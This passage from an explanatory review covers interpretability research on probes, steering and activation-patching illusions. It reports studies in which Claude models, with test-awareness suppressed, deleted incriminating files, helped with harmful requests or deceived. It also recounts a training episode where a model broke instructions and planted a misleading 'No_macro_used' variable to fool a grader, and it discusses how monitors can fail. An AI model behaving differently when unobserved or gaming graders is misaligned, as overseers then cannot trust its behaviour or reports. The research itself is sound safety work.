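Across the 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". This imbalance is partly because only 90 answers were "False" to begin with, but the edit also changed a larger share of the "True" answers (12%) than of the "False" ones (4%).

The edit lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0%. Since 90 answers changed, about 16 went from wrong to right and about 74 from right to wrong. The model had been told to answer incorrectly, so the edit made it follow its instructions slightly better, which is the opposite of what someone editing truth features to prevent lying would want. The edit removed features that count as evidence for "True", so the model said "False" more often, whatever the facts.

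### Separate circuits for the probe and the next word

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, used attribution graphs to study the same question. For each prompt, they built the usual graph, which traces what produces the next token, and a second graph, which traces what raises a probe's score. The two can differ, for example, when a harassment report quotes an insult and the model continues with the harmless word "removed". The usual graph then explains "removed" but not how the model detected the insult.

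They then ablated the features that appeared in only one of the graphs, or in both. In Gemma-2-2B, the results for toxicity and truth were:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
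| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Toxicity is fairly separate from the model's output, since removing the toxicity probe's own features cut the toxicity score by more than half and never changed the next token. Truth is less separate. Most of the truth score depended on features that also helped produce the next token, and removing even the truth probe's own features changed that token a quarter of the time.

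The 100% rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because Palit and colleagues had picked those features for their influence on the next token. Predicting the next token is also a different task from judging whether a statement is true, and a model might ignore truth when it continues a text but use it when someone asks a question. The researchers report the same separation in Llama-3.2-1B, but its truth probe was only 55% accurate at the layer they used, where guessing would score 50%, so we can learn almost nothing about truth from its results.

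### Suppressing the representation of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly caused the model's low rate of deception. Anthropic had meanwhile tested this possibility by intervening on the model.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports tests run before the model's release, describes 14 vectors that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. For example, one prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing and the other described it as having a conversation. Anthropic steered the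 model away from one vector at a time, at every token position.

The main test used 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence against the model. Without steering, the model said it seemed to be in a test in over 80% of them, and it never misbehaved. Steering away from any of the 14 vectors made it say this less often. With some vectors, the model also began to misbehave, usually in 1% to 5% of scenarios and at most in 8% to 9%. It never misbehaved when steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without any steering.

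In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. With the "testing" vector suppressed, it deleted them. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that awareness of being tested can affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't express it.

The random features make it unlikely that strong steering in just any direction would have had this effect. They are a weaker control for the four vectors from paired prompts, because Anthropic matched the random features' length only to that of the SAE features. Anthropic also mentions that a vector might combine awareness with something closer to ethics, so that suppressing it would weaken both. It considers this less likely, since neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad behaviour. In the file-deletion example, the steering may simply have damaged the model's reasoning.

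The effect varied between tests. Suppression led to misbehaviour in only one or a few of Anthropic's 50 scenarios about sabotaging research. In a test about financial crimes, the rate of misbehaviour stayed at zero.

#### Does the signal matter without steering?

To see whether these features affect ordinary behaviour, Anthropic sampled ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios, using an earlier version of the model that misbehaved slightly more often. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted misbehaviour weakly, but better than chance. The emotion vectors in the same model had done much better, with their natural activity closely predicting their steering effects.

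A feature can affect a model's behaviour even if it predicts that behaviour weakly. If it is strongly active in almost every artificial scenario, it can improve behaviour in all of them and still explain little of the difference between one response and another. Anthropic found that the "fake or suspicious content" feature became more active on these scenarios during training, and that suppressing it increased misbehaviour. Anthropic concludes that the feature is probably responsible for part of the model's improvement on these tests.

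#### Tests on the 2026 models

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic used better-matched control vectors, made from neutral pairs of sentences such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing one of the four awareness vectors moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits, in which another model plays out long scenarios with the model under test. The increase was mainly in helping people with harmful requests. The other three awareness vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector.

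Steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested in the blackmail test. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in words and found that the steered model's activations still often showed signs of this awareness, even though the model had almost stopped mentioning tests. The model may therefore have avoided blackmail partly because it still recognised the test.

A rise in misbehaviour when awareness of being tested is suppressed also has more than one possible explanation. Anthropic suggests that the model may recognise misuse, including by real users, partly by checking whether a request is a test. If so, suppressing this awareness would disable a safeguard that also works outside tests, and the steered model's behaviour would be poor evidence of how the unsteered model behaves in real use.

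The results for other models differ mainly on deception. In an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again found more cooperation with misuse, but only a slight increase in deception. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppressing awareness increased deception more than in recent earlier models, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *I Read All 232 Pages of the Opus 4.7 System Card*. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects".

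These experiments don't include a case where the answer is known in advance. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently in evaluations. If suppressing awareness of being tested made such a model behave as it does outside tests, a null result on a normal model would be more convincing.

### What a monitor needs

A monitor is a detector run on a deployed model to flag outputs for review. It has to be accurate, but the model doesn't have to use the signal it detects. A lie detector may even depend on the model's answers sometimes differing from that signal. In the Gemma experiment, the probe separated true statements from false ones while the model answered "True" to nearly everything. Flagging cases where the model answered "True" and the probe classified the statement as false would have caught many of the wrong answers. If the probe's signal had fully determined the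 answers, the two would always have agreed, and the probe would have provided no information beyond the answers themselves.

A probe direction can have a causal effect on a model's answers without being a good monitor. The "likely" direction changed LLaMA-2's answers strongly, but as a detector of truth it failed whenever the probable statement was false. High accuracy on familiar data doesn't make a probe a good monitor either. Palit and colleagues found that one of the most informative features for their truth probe responded to place names. That helps with "The capital of France is Berlin" but may not help at all with a false claim about medicine. The most important test of a monitor is on inputs unlike its training data, including negated statements, new topics and prompts with instructions to deceive.

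Causal evidence matters more if a developer trains the model to avoid alarms. In the toy network from the first section, training could erase the concept from h₂ without affecting the output, which would disable a probe on h₂, but erasing it from h₁ would ruin the output. A signal that the model relies on should be harder for training to remove, although training might still move it into a form that the probe can't read. None of the experiments described here tests this.

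The distinction between representing a concept and using it also matters for explaining what a monitor finds. Using a tool that describes activations in words, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of Claude Mythos Preview's turns in audits, mostly unspoken, but in only about 0.3% of its turns in internal coding work. A comparison like this can help developers find tests that look artificial, whether or not the awareness changes the model's behavior. In one training episode, the model used macros despite instructions not to, and defined an unused variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The tool's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing of the kind. That is reason enough for a person to inspect the episode. But Anthropic did not test whether the hidden signal caused this behavior, so it can't yet say that the model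 cheated because it represented a grader.

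## Can an intervention succeed by a route the model never uses?

Swapping or steering a representation can produce the predicted answer through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. When that happens, researchers are wrong to conclude, as they usually do from a successful prediction, that the model works out its answer from the representation they changed. Strong steering is the obvious way to activate such a pathway, but a swap can also activate it, even when the swapped-in value comes from a real run and keeps its natural size.

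### An unused copy and a silent unit

Suppose a network's hidden state has three numbers, (a, b, c), and its output is

y = c + 3b

On ordinary inputs, c is the real signal and is either −1 or 1. The number a is a copy of c but doesn't appear in the output formula, and b is always 0. The network's answer is the sign of y.

A researcher who doesn't know the formula looks for the signal in a and b, and tests the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. In the target run, (a, b) is (−1, 0), so its dot product with v is −1/√2. In the source run, (a, b) is (1, 0), so the dot product is 1/√2. The swap therefore adds √2 times v to the target state, which raises both a and b by 1.

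| Copied from the source run | a | b | c | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| c | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| b | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| a and b | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Only the part of (a, b) along v | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The answer flips as the researcher predicted, although c hasn't changed and b never varies naturally. But copying the full value of a, b or both has no effect.

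Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. A swap along a direction changes the output only if the two runs differ along that direction and the output responds to it. Here the difference comes from a, which they call disconnected, and the response comes from b, which they call dormant. In their toy network, y = c + 2b, so the swap gives exactly 1, and the size of the output looks natural too.

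### The same effect in GPT-2

A transformer's MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then mixes them into the 768 numbers of the residual stream. So at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations, three quarters of the total, have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the name task, where GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on whether this name came first or second, and that the MLP layer between them contributes little. Using distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions to swap, Makelov and colleagues found one direction for this information in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream. They then repeated each swap without the direction's disconnected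 part. In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from everything later in the model, so they instead removed the part that the three main name-copying heads don't read.

The second column below shows how much the swap reduces the model's preference for the right name, as a percentage of its usual preference. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the aim of the swap.

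| Swapped | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, the same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, entire hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, the same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, entire state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

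In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. The direction learned there had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most changes which name the copying heads attend to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

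Overfitting to particular names can't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger. This is the best evidence against concluding that the layer has a learned role, since random weights contain no learned information about names.

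They found a similar pattern when they changed facts in GPT-2 XL, for example by making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This may explain why other researchers had found that ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on one direction, and that this intervention almost completely stops working without its disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about where a model stores a fact.

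### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They think these directions show how networks spread information over many units.

Wu and colleagues argue that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects correct explanations. In the toy network with y = c + 2b, the direction for c alone is clearly the right answer. But it isn't at right angles to every disconnected direction, and when they removed its disconnected part, the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), had only 20% of the original effect.

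That figure depends on keeping the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one before the swap, it has the full effect. But the rescaled remainder of the misleading direction does too, because the output is a single number and responds to only one direction in the hidden state. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP layers write 768 numbers, so the test can separate different directions there, as the results for the name task suggest.

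Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In their own study of Alpaca, swaps typically gave the predicted answer about 85% of the time. They add that a fall in preference can look large without mattering. For example, if a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name falls by about half. Makelov and colleagues reply that circuits often have several components doing the same job, so three components with this effect would together change the answer.

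The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that only forces the source's answer would pass this test, but Wu and colleagues would expect it to fail on any other pair.

The two sides largely agree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the name task, the predicted answer appeared in 70% of swaps in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two sides disagree about what the MLP result means. It could mean that the layer plays no part in the task, or that it contains two signals that normally cancel. In the worked case, swapping along (1, 1)/√2 raises y by 3, swapping along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 3, and swapping along both leaves y unchanged.

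Both descriptions fit the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first because an illusory direction should exist in almost any MLP layer between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those layers contained cancelling signals. They admit that this choice depends on treating components such as MLP layers as meaningful units. In the toy network, rotating the hidden state makes the misleading direction look like the real one. Under either description, though, the claim that GPT-2 relies on this layer for name order fails, because the layer's total contribution is close to zero or slightly harmful.

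### When an altered state leaves the natural region

The misleading swap produced a state with a = 0 and b = 1, which no ordinary input produces. Grant and colleagues show that such states are hard to avoid. In their circle example, two values that each occur naturally combine into a point outside the circle. More generally, if the natural states fill a convex region (one without dents or holes), swapping single numbers is guaranteed to stay inside only when the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, any natural value of one number can occur with any natural values of the others, so the guarantee fails when the numbers are correlated.

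Grant and colleagues found unnatural states in language models after difference-in-means patches, SAE reconstructions and learned swaps. But an unnatural state isn't harmful in itself. Suppose the later layers respond only to the sign of a number q, and q is 1 when another number p is low and 3 when p is high. Copying q = 1 into a run with a high p creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because q is still positive.

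Grant and colleagues contrast this with a small network in which three units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two kinds of input. The researchers computed the average difference between the class A and class B states and added it to the class B states.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
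| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The same vector flips both kinds of class B input, but by different routes. For the first kind, the whole score comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates. For the second, the three units take exactly the values they have for a natural class A input. Both scores also occur naturally, so we can't tell from the output which flip used the normal route.

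One possible check is to move each altered state to the nearest point in the natural class A region and see whether the flip survives. In this network neither flip survives, because that nearest point is the average of the two natural class A states, which scores 0. The check correctly rejects the flip through unit 3, but it also rejects the one that gave the units natural values.

An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts, so testing a single context could miss them. Grant and colleagues added a context number to the network, and a third class, C, that becomes more likely as this number rises. At 0.5, the state with unit 3 active still gives class A. At 0.9 it gives class C, although natural states don't give class C at that value.

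### Planting hidden pathways

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeeded by the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created known cases by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. The two tasks were choosing "are" or "is" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after one such as "The king from Paris said that".

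A planted unit measures how far the input to a later MLP layer lies along some direction, and becomes active only above a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold slightly above the highest value on any prompt in their tests, so the unit stays inactive on those prompts and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes the value past the threshold activates the unit, which can change the answer.

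They planted 24 such units at a time, in four versions. In one version, the units wrote directly to the output. In two others, the units pushed either one existing neuron or 64 of them outside their usual ranges. In the hardest version, the units pushed 128 neurons but kept each within its usual range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 set-ups. Whenever an intervention produced the intended answer, they switched off the planted pathways and ran it again. If the answer reverted, the intervention had succeeded by the wrong route.

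#### Distance from natural states

In Liu and Chen's tests on the "he" or "she" task, the altered states in wrong-route successes tended to lie closer to natural states than those in genuine successes did, so a large distance from natural states was not a reliable warning sign. They measured the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states. They scored each measure by how often it placed a random wrong-route success farther from natural states than a random genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. Both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model.

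Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking intervention can change the model's decision through a planted pathway, while the normal route requires a larger intervention. The effect may therefore depend partly on how sensitive they made the planted pathways.

A third measure, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction. It scored from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and pathway. *reward-lens* uses this distance to flag unnatural patches, and treats a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is large. But successful interventions usually have large effects, so whether they are labeled harmful would depend mostly on a distance that Liu and Chen found unreliable.

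#### Testing the later layers

Liu and Chen's alternative examines the units after the intervention. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record each later MLP neuron's usual range at the final token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end.
2. Carry out the intervention and note the answer.
3. Repeat it while holding every later neuron within its usual range for that answer, one layer after another.
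4. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

With D for the logit difference between the two answers after the intervention, and D_held for the same difference in step 3, the score is

hidden contribution = max(0, sign(D)·(D − D_held)) / typical size of D on ordinary prompts

Suppose a later unit in the worked case passes 3b on to the output. This unit is always 0 on ordinary inputs, so step 3 holds it at 0 and y falls from 2 back to −1. The typical size of y is 1, so the hidden contribution is 3. If the researcher had swapped c instead, the later unit would have stayed at 0 and the hidden contribution would have been 0.

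The test worked well when the planted pathways pushed individual units out of range, and much less reliably when they didn't. The ranges below cover all four models and both tasks:

| Planted pathway | Distance from natural states | Holding units in range | Holding units in range, after correcting combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some units leave their range | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
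| Every unit stays in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The first row makes the test look better than it is. When a planted unit is silent on every ordinary prompt, holding it within its ordinary range switches it off, which is also how Liu and Chen identified the wrong-route successes. They treat these results as a sanity check.

In the second row, holding each neuron in range changes little because no neuron has left its range. The test in the last column first moves the later activations towards combinations seen in similar ordinary runs. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on the "are" or "is" task in Qwen, but on the "he" or "she" task the scores reached only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. No version of the test reliably detects this kind of pathway.

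### Do unmodified models have hidden pathways?

Liu and Chen then ran the test on the original models, counting interventions with a hidden contribution above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical ordinary preference. For standard methods, including whole-state patching, difference in means and DAS, these interventions made up at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and Pythia and none in Qwen.

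The researchers also tried to make DAS succeed by a route the model never uses. They trained it again but excluded the direction it had found before and the directions along which natural states vary most. If the excluded directions contained all of the real signal, any remaining success would have to come from somewhere else. In Pythia-6.9B, when they excluded the earlier direction and only the single most variable one, DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes had a hidden contribution above 1. The model probably represents the signal in more directions than the researchers had excluded.

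In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the hidden contribution on the "are" or "is" task was above 1 in 49 of 154 successful interventions with one variable direction excluded, and in 47 of 155 with four excluded. On the "he" or "she" task, the shares were 12% to 14%. All of these cases came from interventions at the final token, and in them the intervention pushed ordinary neurons beyond their usual ranges rather than activating normally silent ones. Liu and Chen call them candidates for success by an unused route, because holding neurons in range can make later components compensate, and nobody knows which route the unmodified model uses.

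The near absence elsewhere is reassuring only about hidden pathways in which units leave their range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes when units left their range, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed in range. The test also does not cover attention or earlier token positions. This may matter, because *Whose Effect Is It?* found learned directions that had effects at places where swapping the entire state had no significant effect, and most of that influence passed through changes in attention.

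### Lowering the risk

Natural source values help, but they aren't enough, since the misleading swap in the worked case used one. A useful first step is to swap the entire state at the same place. If that has no effect but swapping a part of the state does, the part's effect needs another explanation. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

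The comparison can mislead when other token positions still contain the old information. One pair of film reviews differed in two words. Swapping the state at only one of those words, in an early layer of a small Qwen model, moved the answer about half as far as swapping the whole layer.

The strength of an intervention also matters. Liu and Chen planted the hidden pathways, then applied DAS directions trained on the original models at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength. On the "he" or "she" task in the Pythia models, in 39% to 63% of the successes, more than half of the final preference came from planted pathways that push units out of range. Liu and Chen deliberately placed those pathways just beyond the natural range, so these figures don't estimate the risk in ordinary models. But they show that a direction learned without any hidden pathway can activate one when applied too strongly.

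Directions that training has selected for their effect need the most caution. When Liu and Chen trained DAS with the same kinds of pathway already in place, 81% to 100% of its successes on "he" or "she" went mainly through those pathways. On "are" or "is", the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, which has a strong natural signal for that choice. Training seems to favor whichever route is easier, and a high success rate doesn't show which route that was.

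Changing the training objective can help. DAS is usually trained to make the new answer as likely as possible. *Whose Effect Is It?* instead trained it to match the effect of changing the whole input. In 14 models, this reduced DAS's effect just before the output from far above that target to close to it. Liu and Chen added a penalty for unnatural activity in the later layers of GPT-2. When the task was to predict "he" or "she", the share of successes that went mainly through planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty helped training choose the normal route only when that route was available. When they also excluded the real signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still used planted pathways.

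Other researchers choose a subspace without selecting for the intervention's effect, or subtract the effect an arbitrary subspace would have. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, then patches them in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses DAS but compares it with a random subspace and counts only the effect above a baseline. Neither precaution rules out a hidden pathway, so researchers still need to check the later layers.

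Someone who only wants to control a model may not care which route an intervention takes, as long as it keeps working. Even then, unnatural states can be a sign that the intervention will work less well on new data. Grant and colleagues trained 30 maps for swapping variables in small artificial networks and tested each on classes it hadn't seen. The further a map's altered states had been from natural ones in training, the less accurate it was on the new classes (R² = 0.73). They had trained the maps in three different ways, which could explain part of this relationship.
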